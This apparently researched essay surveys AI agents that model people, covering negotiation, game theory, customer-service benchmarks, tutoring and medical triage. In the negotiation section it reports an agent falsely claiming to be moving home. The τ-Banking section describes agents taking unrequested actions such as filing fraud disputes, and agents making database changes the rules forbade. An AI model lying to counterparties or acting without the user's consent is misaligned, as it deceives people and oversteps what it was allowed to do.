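The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as the others did, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and the stronger model in the other, 11 preferred their outcome with Haiku. A seller who doesn't know what the buyer would have paid can't easily tell that they sold too cheaply. This was a small trial among colleagues with little reason to exploit each other, so the losses could be larger in a real market.

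Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices in this trial. Instructions mattered much more in the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, though participants there had spent several days refining theirs to win prizes. One of Anthropic's agents falsely said, without being prompted, that it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. If so, the agent was imitating people rather than using a trained bargaining tactic.

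### Games that don't require a model of the opponent

A program can beat people at a game that involves deception without studying them. In 2019, the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker. It had learned by playing against copies of itself, and it did not adapt to its opponents' habits. It still bluffed them successfully, although nobody had given it examples of bluffing or told it to bluff.

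Pluribus's methods come from the theory of equilibrium. Players are in equilibrium when no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Bluffing can be part of such a strategy. Suppose the pot contains £100 and you bet another £100, sometimes with an unbeatable hand and sometimes with a worthless one. Your opponent can call, which means paying £100 to see your cards, and she wins £200 if you were bluffing. If you bluff in one third of these bets, she gains 1/3 × £200 and loses 2/3 × £100 on average, which cancel out. She then does no better by calling than by folding, whatever her personality. The right amount of bluffing depends only on the sizes of the pot and the bet.

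In a balanced two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average. This guarantee doesn't extend to six-player poker, but the method worked there anyway. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that this may be because poker offers players few opportunities to cooperate. Its rules also fix the legal moves and the cards in the deck, so a program can calculate how likely each hand is. When two people haggle over a camera, both can gain from a deal, and no fixed rules let a program calculate what the camera is worth to the buyer.

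Diplomacy is a board game in which players can form alliances. Meta's researchers first built a program that learned to play it without messages, entirely by playing against itself. The program was superhuman in a two-player version but did badly with several human players, because it had learned habits that potential human allies didn't share. Meta's later program, Cicero, needed data from human games to avoid this problem, but the data mostly taught it how people in general behave, which is easier than understanding each person individually.

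Auction rules can make it unnecessary to think about rivals. In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the camera is worth £100 to you. If the highest rival bid is £80, bidding £100 wins the camera for £80, and bidding less either changes nothing or loses you a £20 gain. If the highest rival bid is £120, you can win only by paying £20 more than the camera is worth to you. Bidding £100 is therefore at least as good as any other bid, whatever your rivals do.

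This assumes that you know what the camera is worth to you, that your rivals' bids would not change your mind about it, that bidders don't collude, and that the auctioneer follows the rules. The seller also still has to choose between £60 and £100, this time as the reserve price, the minimum he will accept. If only one buyer turns up, she pays that price, so the better choice still depends on p.

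Bargaining itself has an exact solution if both sides know enough about each other. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two people take turns to propose how to divide a sum of money, and each refusal causes a delay that makes the money worth less to them. Say that a delay of one round reduces its value to a fraction δ₁ for one person and δ₂ for the other. Let x be the share that the first person keeps when proposing, and y the share that the second keeps when proposing. Each should offer the other just enough to make waiting pointless:

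x = 1 − δ₂y and y = 1 − δ₁x

Substituting one into the other gives x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). If both fractions are 0.9, then x = 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. Suppose the seller knows that the camera is worth £100 to the buyer, and she knows that he would accept £40. They have £60 to divide, so he should ask for about £71.60, and she should accept immediately.

The solution requires each side to know the other's patience and limit, and to know that the other will reason the same way. Liang and Xu told both agents how patient each was, which explained 90% of the variation in how they divided the gains across the experimental conditions. Outside an experiment, a buyer in a hurry will probably say she isn't.

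Rubinstein's bargainers also have only one sum to divide. In an open conversation, either side can bring up something new. The buyer might offer £50 now and £30 next month, or ask the seller to include a lens he hadn't thought of selling. He then has to decide whether she is likely to pay the £30, or what the lens is worth to him. He might also wonder whether the lens is what she wanted all along.

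Some real negotiations are repetitive enough that a system can mostly avoid modeling its opponent. Since 2022, Walmart has used an automated system to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one. Unlike someone selling one camera to one buyer, a company with thousands of similar contracts can learn from past deals which terms suppliers usually accept, or replace haggling with an auction if its suppliers agree to take part.

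## Service, tutoring and assistance: modelling the person being helped

A customer, pupil or employer usually wants the helper to succeed and will answer questions honestly, unlike a buyer who may hide what a camera is worth to her. The difficulty for the helper is that people unknowingly ask for the wrong thing, give right answers for the wrong reasons, or act on false beliefs.

### What the request leaves out

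*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes a customer who asks an airline to change a flight on a basic economy ticket, which the airline's rules don't allow. An agent could correctly refuse and end the conversation, but the customer would still have the wrong flight. The better reply is to offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one, which the rules allow. To think of this, the agent has to infer the goal behind her request.

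Suppose a tutor asks which is larger, 0.35 or 0.2, and a pupil correctly chooses 0.35. When the tutor asks why, the pupil explains that 35 is more than 2. This pupil will also think that 0.35 is larger than 0.4. A tutor who only marks answers would move on, but one who suspected the misconception could expose it with one more question.

Suppose a man tells his assistant to delete a report from his laptop, explaining that he has copied it to a shared drive. But the copying failed, so the laptop has the only copy. His instruction is clear, and any computer can carry it out. A good assistant would tell him about the failure first, since he would surely withdraw the instruction if he knew. If he had just said "delete the report", the assistant would also have had to guess his reason.

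### Estimating what a pupil knows

Tutoring programs have modelled pupils for decades with a method called Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in the 1990s. The program keeps one number for each skill, the probability p that the pupil has mastered it, and updates this number after every answer. It needs three other numbers:

- the slip rate s, the chance that a pupil who has the skill answers wrongly anyway
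- the guess rate g, the chance that a pupil who lacks the skill answers correctly
- the learning rate t, the chance that a pupil who lacks the skill picks it up from one practice question

After a correct answer, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of mastery:

p′ = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

Say that p is 0.4, s is 0.1 and g is 0.2. The probability that the pupil has the skill and answers correctly is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the probability that the pupil lacks it and guesses correctly is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. After a correct answer, the estimate that the pupil has the skill therefore rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. The program then allows for learning from the question itself, which, with t at 0.1, raises the estimate to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775. A wrong answer would have lowered the estimate to 0.04/0.52, or about 0.08, and allowing for learning would then have raised it to about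 0.17.

Two more correct answers raise the estimate from 0.775 to about 0.95 and then 0.99, and a program would typically stop setting questions on the skill at about that point. This bounded calculation works well if the guess rate is right. But the pupil who compares decimals as if they were whole numbers isn't guessing. If the longer decimal happens to be larger in all three questions, this pupil gets every one right, and the program records that someone with a serious misconception has almost certainly mastered decimals.

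A teacher can help a tutoring program detect a misconception about decimals by including questions that compare numbers like 0.35 and 0.4, and by giving the program a separate number for the misconception. To do this, the teacher must already know how pupils go wrong, because the program can detect only the misconceptions on its list.

### Inferring what someone wants

An assistant can often infer a goal from what someone does. The probability of a goal g after an action a is proportional to how likely the action would be if that were the goal, multiplied by how likely the goal was beforehand:

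P(g | a) ∝ P(a | g) P(g)

Suppose the man with the laptop wants either to free up space or to keep confidential documents from its next user, and the assistant initially gives these goals probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. He then deletes several tiny files about clients. If someone who wanted space would do this 10% of the time, and someone worried about confidentiality 80% of the time, the probability of the confidentiality goal rises to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07), or about 77%. The assistant should then retry the failed copy and delete the report from the laptop. If he only wanted space, it could instead suggest removing some old videos.

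Researchers usually get P(a | g) by assuming that people choose roughly sensibly. They make the probability of each action proportional to exp(βQ(a, g)), where Q(a, g) measures how well action a serves goal g. When β is zero the person acts at random, and when it is large the person nearly always picks the best action.

This goes wrong when the person is mistaken about the facts. An assistant that assumed the man knew about the failed copy would conclude that he was happy to lose the report. It has to consider what he believes as well as what he wants, so it needs the probability of each combination of a goal g and a belief b:

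P(g, b | a) ∝ P(a | g, b) P(g) P(b)

The psychologists Chris Baker and Rebecca Saxe, with colleagues, built models of this type that reproduce people's judgements about simple scenes quite well. The scenes have only a handful of possible goals and beliefs, and the researchers listed them all. Nobody can write such a list for an office worker, who might delete a file because of a lawsuit or a quarrel with a co-author.

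A machine that can infer what a person wants must still decide when to act. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on θ, a quantity representing what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the machine starts with only a probability for each possible value. The machine therefore has a reason to watch the person, and to ask before doing anything drastic.

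A version of the laptop example shows how this works. Say that deleting the report is worth 1 if the man would still want it gone after learning the facts, and −20 if he wouldn't. Interrupting him with a question costs 0.1. If q is the probability that he would still want it gone, the two options are worth:

delete at once: q − 20(1 − q)

ask first: q − 0.1

Most people would not want an assistant that asks about every file. Asking is better when 20(1 − q) is more than 0.1, so the assistant should ask unless it is over 99.5% sure. If the user could easily download the file again, the loss might be 0.2 instead of 20, and the assistant should ask only if q is below one half.

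The assistance game explains well why a helper should be uncertain, but it assumes people know more than they do. In the original version the person can see the state of the world, so researchers have to extend it to cover someone who doesn't know that a copy failed. The game also assumes that people know what they want. The airline customer may not know whether she would pay £80 more to travel on Thursday until somebody offers her the option.

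### Predicting beliefs and acting on them

Language models don't use any of these formulas explicitly, but psychologists have tested whether the models can still keep track of what people believe. In a typical false-belief task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model must say what she thinks is in the bag. To get it right, the model has to answer from her point of view rather than report what is actually in the bag, just as the assistant must do for the man with the laptop.

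Michal Kosinski had a research assistant write forty new tasks, so that the models could not have memorised them. A model got credit for a task only if it answered eight versions correctly, including some in which the character's belief was true. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field.

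Tomer Ullman (2023) made small changes to the story that removed the false belief. If the bag is transparent, for example, the character can see the popcorn whatever the label says. GPT-3.5 often still gave the answer to the original story. *ToMBench* (2024) compares such failures to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's movements. Kosinski's eight versions rule out a model that always repeats the label, but not one that handles familiar variations and fails on unusual ones. Such failures matter here because people who need help often have unusual problems.

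*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared models with 1,907 people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better at recognising false beliefs, hints and misdirection. It did badly on faux pas, stories in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. When asked whether the speaker knew the relevant fact, GPT-4 tended to reply that the story didn't make this clear. But it usually chose correctly when asked whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not known, so it seems to have made the inference but declined to commit to it.

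Riemer and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, think that most of these tests measure the wrong thing. They distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what someone else will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to it. They had language models play simple games with simple partners. A model can predict, for example, that a partner who always plays rock will play it again, and still not play paper to win. They found that models could predict well but adapt poorly, and also the reverse.

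This objection matters more for assistance than the argument about whether models "really" have a theory of mind. If the assistant deletes the man's report, he loses it even if the assistant could have passed a written test about what he believed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), another overview, still describes a gap between what models predict and what they do. It also mentions a test on which GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored only slightly above chance, but both models date from 2024, so the result is a poor guide to current systems.

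### Customer service under test

Tests of customer-service agents measure what an agent does. The best-known is τ-bench, from Sierra, a company that sells such agents. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money. The instructions add that she is "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

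The agent has a written policy and a set of tools to read and change a database of orders or flights. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database is exactly as it should be and whether the agent gave the customer any information she needed. An agent that does nine of ten things correctly scores zero for that task.

Yao and colleagues also measured how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats the same task. If an agent succeeds in c of n tries at a task, the chance that k tries picked at random from those n are all successes is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. They call the average of this chance over all tasks pass^k. For example, an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 tries at a task scores 56/120, or about 47%, on that task for k = 3.

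GPT-4o, the best model tested, succeeded on 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. It succeeded on all eight tries for fewer than 25% of the retail tasks. That is bad for a shop with thousands of similar customers, but it is much higher than the roughly 2% (0.612⁸) we would expect if every task had the same 61.2% chance of success. So GPT-4o solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

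Yao and colleagues examined 36 failures by an agent handling retail requests. In 55% the agent used or gave wrong details, in 25% it took the wrong kind of action, and in 19% it did only part of the job. One customer wanted the agent to correct a wrong address in all her orders, but it stopped after checking one.

Later models do far better on the same kinds of task. τ²-bench added telephone support, where customers can use tools too, as people do when technical support asks them to change a setting (*MUA-RL*, 2025). The agent therefore has to guide the customer through the repair. *GRADUS* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 92% on these tasks and averaged 90% across all three areas of the benchmark.

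Sierra then released a harder benchmark, *τ-Banking*, in March 2026. Its policy is spread over 698 documents, and a typical task needs information from about 19 of them. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that the best model at launch succeeded on 25.5% of tasks, and on about 40% even when given the right documents. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes another benchmark, which includes business tasks where the customer's first message can leave out facts that the agent has to ask for.

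| Test | Model | One try | Every try | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | under 25% (8 tries) | Yao and colleagues |
| τ²-bench, average | Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 82% (3 tries) | *GRADUS* |
| τ-Banking, at launch | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (4 tries) | Sierra |
| τ-Banking, later in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (4 tries) | Sierra |

The number of tries varies, so the figures in the "every try" column aren't directly comparable. All the tests still show a drop, which is smaller for the newer models on the older tasks.

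Some of the behaviour that separated good agents from bad ones in τ-Banking looks like attention to the customer. When a customer became frustrated or mentioned a medical emergency halfway through, GPT-5.5 searched the documents again for a procedure that might now apply. Weaker models kept to their original plan. Many models also took the correct action but added seemingly helpful steps that the customer hadn't agreed to, such as filing a fraud dispute along with an order for a replacement card.

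### How bounded are the service tests?

Automatic marking requires a single right outcome, so these benchmarks leave out the ambiguity in real customers' requests, which is much of what makes customer service difficult. Yao and colleagues ran each task repeatedly and rewrote the customer's instructions until they were sure that no ambiguity remained. For instance, if a customer hadn't decided how to pay, they specified a payment method.

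Even after this effort, some of the outcomes marked as correct were wrong. Defining the right outcome was hard even though the passengers and rules were invented. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a public table of agents' scores, keeps only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks. The other 24 had faults, such as answer keys that included cancellations the policy prohibited. The best agent scored 83.1% on the remaining tasks.

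The older tasks also seem learnable by practice. In *GRADUS*, Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than Opus 4.5, averaged 83% after training for this kind of environment, but it succeeded on all three tries only 68% of the time. This is some evidence that a fairly narrow system can handle service work with fixed rules, tools and outcomes.

Simulated customers are probably easier to serve than real ones. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes a "benevolence bias", in which language models playing customers tend to be too cooperative. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that such models are unreliable stand-ins for people. A customer who is angry, or who leaves out an important but embarrassing detail, demands more of an agent than a simulated one like Mei Davis.

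Companies that use these agents have no answer key, so they may ask another language model to judge the conversations. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared this method with τ²-bench's own scoring in 2,160 conversations and found that the two agreed only 56.2% of the time. In 11 conversations the agent made a change to the database that the rules forbade, and the judge approved at least 10. A stronger judge still approved 6. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether a change was expected with whether one had happened. This is a good argument for narrow checks, provided someone has worked out beforehand which changes to expect.

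### Assistants with access to someone's life

A personal assistant has no written policy to follow, and what its user wants can depend on anything in their email or calendar. CAR-bench tests assistants that control functions in a car. On its leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three tries on 80% of ordinary tasks, but on only 46% of tasks where the request was ambiguous.

ShellBench gives agents multi-step personal tasks using simulated emails, calendars, receipts and chats, some of them out of date. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch article, reports that the agents ignored the need to collect a child from school in 79.5% of cases. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, but it succeeded in all three tries on fewer than half of the tasks.

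A parent who asks an assistant to arrange an afternoon wouldn't think to add that someone must still pick up the child from school. The time limit in Yampolskiy's tic-tac-toe assignment is left unwritten in the same way, but the pickup concerns a particular family. An agent that overlooks the pickup may well be able to say, if asked, that parents want their children collected from school. Riemer and colleagues would predict this failure to use the knowledge unprompted. The failure could also have a more mundane cause, such as not opening the calendar.

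### When a narrow model of the pupil is enough

Tutoring provides the best evidence that helping people does not require a deep model of them. VanLehn summarised his 2011 review of experiments in *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning* (2012). Each effect size in the review is the difference between the average scores of pupils with and without tutoring, divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

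| Type of tutoring | What the tutor responds to | Effect size compared with no tutoring | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based program | The final answer | 0.31 | 165 |
| Step-based program | Each step of the solution | 0.76 | 28 |
| Substep-based program | The reasoning behind each step | 0.40 | 26 |
| Human tutor | Anything | 0.79 | 10 |

With an effect size of 0.76, an average tutored pupil would score higher than about 78% of untutored pupils. Step-based programs come very close to human tutors on this measure, using only a record of which expected steps the pupil has taken and an estimate of a few skills.

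However, the two averages come from different experiments. In the ten comparisons that tested human tutors directly against step-based programs, the tutors were ahead by 0.21, but only three of the differences were statistically reliable. du Boulay (2015) adds that VanLehn found neither type as effective as expert human tutors. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016) pooled 50 evaluations and found a median gain of 0.66, but the gain depended heavily on whether researchers used standardised tests or their own, and a program that teaches exactly what the test covers has an advantage.

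In direct comparisons, programs that discussed a pupil's reasoning were ahead of those that only checked steps by 0.16, but none of the 11 differences was reliable. Perhaps the programs were bad at conversation, or perhaps human tutors don't diagnose pupils in much depth either. Chi, Siler and Jeong found in 2004 that tutors could judge how much of the correct account a pupil had understood, but not what the pupil believed instead. If so, tutors who notice the misconception behind the right answer about decimals are rarer than one might think, and a program can match ordinary tutors without being able to notice it.

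According to VanLehn, this narrow method requires that experts be able to solve the task in advance, so that the program has a list of correct and mistaken steps to compare with the pupil's. In his example, a program can check that an essay on "Why is the sky blue?" mentions what happens to shorter wavelengths of light. But if the question is "Why are the blues popular?", the program can help only with things like grammar and spelling, because nobody can anticipate the steps of the argument. The method works for subjects where experts have listed the steps, such as algebra and physics, which schools teach a lot of.

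### Chatbots as tutors

A language model will do a pupil's algebra for them. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how this affected nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial covered about fifty classes and four 90-minute maths sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor. According to Knowledge at Wharton, this version included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

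During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group, which had no chatbot, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. Everyone then took an exam alone. The GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group. GPT Tutor's safeguards therefore removed most of the harm but didn't produce a lasting benefit.

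GPT Base mostly gave pupils what they asked for. A pupil who asks for an answer probably does want it at that moment, and a machine that inferred goals from requests would reach the same conclusion. But a tutor is supposed to help the pupil learn, a goal that the pupil may share only on reflection and that nobody can measure until the pupil works without the chatbot. GPT Tutor did better because teachers had supplied the solutions and common mistakes for each problem, the same kind of preparation that older tutoring programs depended on.

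This study covered four sessions at one school and used a 2023 model that often got the mathematics wrong. Later evidence is mixed. FutureEd describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper not yet peer-reviewed, as part of a growing body of evidence that pupils use AI to skip the thinking they would learn from. But Kestin and colleagues reported in 2025 that 194 physics students at Harvard learned more than twice as much from an AI tutor as from a well-run class, in less time. Their tutor, like GPT Tutor, had worked solutions written in advance, and they tested students soon after each lesson.

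Also in 2025, Google and the education company Eedi ran a trial with 165 pupils in British secondary schools. Google's LearnLM model wrote messages to pupils who had made a mistake in mathematics, and a human tutor checked each message before sending it. On the next topic, pupils whose tutors used LearnLM solved 66.2% of new problems, compared with 60.7% for pupils whose tutors wrote their own messages. The tutors sent 76.4% of LearnLM's messages with almost no changes and rewrote or corrected the rest, so the trial can't show how the pupils would have done with LearnLM alone.

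## Medical triage: rare cases and missing information

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. A nurse has a few minutes with each patient to assign a number from 1 to 5. Patients usually want to be helped, but often don't know which facts matter.

### Four questions and five levels

About 94% of emergency departments in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). The nurse works through four questions in order:

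- A. Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing? If so, the patient is level 1.
- B. Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused or in severe pain or distress? If so, the patient is usually level 2.
- C. How many types of resource, such as laboratory tests or X-rays, will the patient need? None means level 5, one means level 4, and more than one means level 3.
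- D. Are the vital signs worrying? For an adult, this means a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or blood oxygen below 92%. If so, the nurse reconsiders the level.

Much of this is bounded. Two blood tests count as one resource, a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two, and crutches don't count. Software could check the vital signs directly from a monitor, and could count the resources if someone told it what the patient would need.

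Suppose a man of 70 limps in and says he tripped on a kerb and hurt his ankle. He is alert, his pulse is 84 and his other vital signs are normal. He will need an X-ray and perhaps crutches, so he is level 4.

### The work that comes before the form

Suppose the nurse asks whether he remembers falling, and he doesn't. He may have fainted rather than tripped, and at his age a faint can come from a dangerous heart rhythm or internal bleeding. She also learns that he takes a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart and can hide the fast pulse that bleeding would cause. She will now probably answer yes to question B, which moves him from level 4 to level 2.

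The form has no question about whether he remembers the fall. The nurse had to notice that his story was incomplete, doubt it, and know what else could make a man of 70 fall. The handbook acknowledges that the method "assumes the user has sufficient clinical knowledge" to recognise instability and judge who is likely to get worse. It gives many warning signs but describes the list as incomplete. Pneumonia can cause stomach pain in a young child, and a heart attack may cause only nausea and tiredness. A patient may not mention that she is pregnant. A patient who looks grey or unusually still might also worry an experienced nurse without fitting any category on the list.

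Even a patient's numerical pain score needs interpreting. Someone who rates the pain of a broken bone at 10 out of 10 can often wait, with ice and painkillers, but someone with the same score from a kidney stone should be assigned level 2.

All this is residual human work, and it is easy to overlook. If a hospital bought software to assign the levels and kept the nurse to enter the answers, the software would seem to be doing triage. If patients then entered their own answers, the man would type that he had tripped and hurt his ankle, and the software would assign him level 4.

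In studies cited by the Emergency Nurses Association, nurses' triage decisions were 59% accurate overall and about 43% accurate on question B, which depends most on judgement. One of these studies found that Black patients in American veterans' hospitals received less urgent scores than white patients. Colleagues sometimes press nurses to lower a patient's level because the department is crowded. A program could therefore make many mistakes and still improve on current practice, as long as it didn't introduce worse ones.

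### How many cases it takes to find a rare failure

Rare conditions make such mistakes hard to find. Suppose a dangerous condition affects one in 2,000 patients, and researchers test a program on 1,000 patients chosen at random. The chance that none of them has the condition is

(1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.61

So about 61% of such tests would not show how the program handles it. Even a program that missed every case would lose only 0.05 percentage points of accuracy on average. But Americans made more than 143 million emergency visits in 2018, and one in 2,000 of those is over 71,000 visits.

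There are also many rare conditions. If 200 of them each affected one in 2,000 patients, up to 10% of patients would have at least one, and a test set of 1,000 randomly chosen patients would, on average, include no cases of about 121 of the conditions.

Researchers can instead look for patients who have the condition. Suppose they find 1,000 and the program misses none. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1,000. That chance falls to 5% when

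p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.003

The researchers can therefore rule out a miss rate above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. That would be an excellent result, but they would have to search the records of about two million people to find 1,000 such patients.

The calculation assumes that the 1,000 cases are independent and resemble the patients the program will later be used on. A thousand rewordings of a single case would provide little evidence about how the program handles other ways the condition can appear. Researchers can only look for conditions they have thought of, a problem that also arises when driverless cars encounter unusual road closures.

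### The asthma patients who looked safe

A large collection of real cases can also mislead. In the 1990s, Rich Caruana and colleagues trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients.

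The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked well. But as *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains, their risk was lower only if doctors treated them "quickly and aggressively". If doctors had followed a model's recommendation to send them home, the patients would have lost the care that made their risk look low.

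To see the problem, suppose that 10% of other pneumonia patients die. Among those with asthma, 5% die with intensive care, but 20% would die at home. The hospital's records show the 5%, because hardly any asthma patients went home. The model has correctly estimated

P(death | asthma, the care these patients usually received)

but the doctors need

P(death | asthma, treatment at home)

More records from the same hospitals wouldn't close this gap. The usual test, checking a model's predictions on patients it hasn't seen, wouldn't reveal it either. The asthma patients in the test data would also have gone to intensive care, so a model that called them low-risk would score well. Someone had to ask how the data arose, and know enough about hospitals to answer, to find the mistake.

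The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which had probably learned the same pattern in a form nobody could read. The researchers judged them too risky for real patients and chose a simpler model. They knew about the asthma pattern and could have corrected for it, but the networks might have learned other such patterns that nobody had noticed.

### When the patient has to supply the facts

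Language models have much wider medical knowledge, but they still depend on what someone tells them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led trial published in 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well people could use them. The 1,298 British participants read scenarios in which they played a patient. They then chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

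When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. Participants using those models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. These participants were no better than the control group at choosing a response, and worse at naming conditions.

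Information got lost in both directions. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the participant's first message left out facts needed to identify the condition. In a conversation about gallstones, for example, the participant didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answers. The models typically suggested two or three conditions, of which only about a third were correct, and participants were bad at choosing between them.

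Two participants asked GPT-4o about the same scenario, bleeding around the brain. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A triage nurse would have asked how the headache began. But the missing information doesn't fully excuse the bad advice, since any headache with a stiff neck needs immediate evaluation according to the triage handbook.

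Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their success on a scenario did not predict how well people would do on it. The trial is limited because its participants weren't ill and worked from scenarios that doctors had written, and because the models date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking questions, but a higher score on complete scenarios wouldn't show that.

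### How urgent is an emergency?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, using 60 written cases in 16 versions each, which varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

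This result is worrying, but the 64 responses covered only severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further 128 responses about strokes and three other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health made no such error. The 52% error rate is therefore weak evidence of how it handles emergencies in general.

In the asthma errors, ChatGPT Health described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, then played it down because he could still speak in full sentences. The case was difficult because its urgency came from how his condition was likely to develop, which a nurse must also judge when answering question B.

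Irrelevant facts also led to errors. ChatGPT Health can display a message directing people in crisis to a helpline. For one suicidal patient, the message appeared in all 16 responses when the case gave only his symptoms and history. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added normal laboratory results, which don't make a suicidal person safer, the message appeared in none of the 16 responses.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected to the study's question format, which made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters and did not let it ask for more information. They gave six other models the basic versions of the 60 cases. On the four emergency cases, the models chose too low a level 17% of the time with the original instructions and 50% of the time when they answered in ordinary prose. Every prose answer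 marked too low advised the patient to see someone the same day, which counted as less than an emergency. In 60% of the prose answers to the emergency cases, the advice depended on something the patient was asked to check or report.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so they can't show that its advice was safe. But their results do show that an error rate measured in one format may not hold in another. They also pointed out that the cases contained exact timings and organised histories that no patient would produce. "The cognitive work of triage has already been performed by whoever authored the prompt", they wrote, so the test leaves out work that people would still have to do.

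Newer models still make dangerous errors on written questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on 150 questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 rated 4 of the 50 high-risk cases as less urgent than they were. Gemini 3.5 Flash did this for 8 and Grok 4.1 for 11. With only 50 cases, ChatGPT-5.5's true rate of underrating high-risk cases like these could plausibly be from about 2% to 19%.

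### From written cases to real patients

Real cases are less tidy than invented ones, but in most studies that use them, a clinician has already gathered the facts. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) used clinical notes from 228,104 pediatric emergency department visits. They showed GPT-5-mini pairs of notes and asked which child was the more urgent case. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did better when the two children differed more in urgency. This is useful evidence that a model can judge urgency from real notes, but it doesn't show that the model could have examined a crying toddler or decided what to ask the parents.

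Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, came closer to testing the actual job by using real triage conversations, but the models still received answers to questions that someone else had chosen to ask.

The strongest evidence from live care comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya. Its tool, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI model to check clinicians' notes as they type and warn them of possible mistakes. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda, which both had an interest in a good result, reported on nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. According to Devex, clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when they had the tool.

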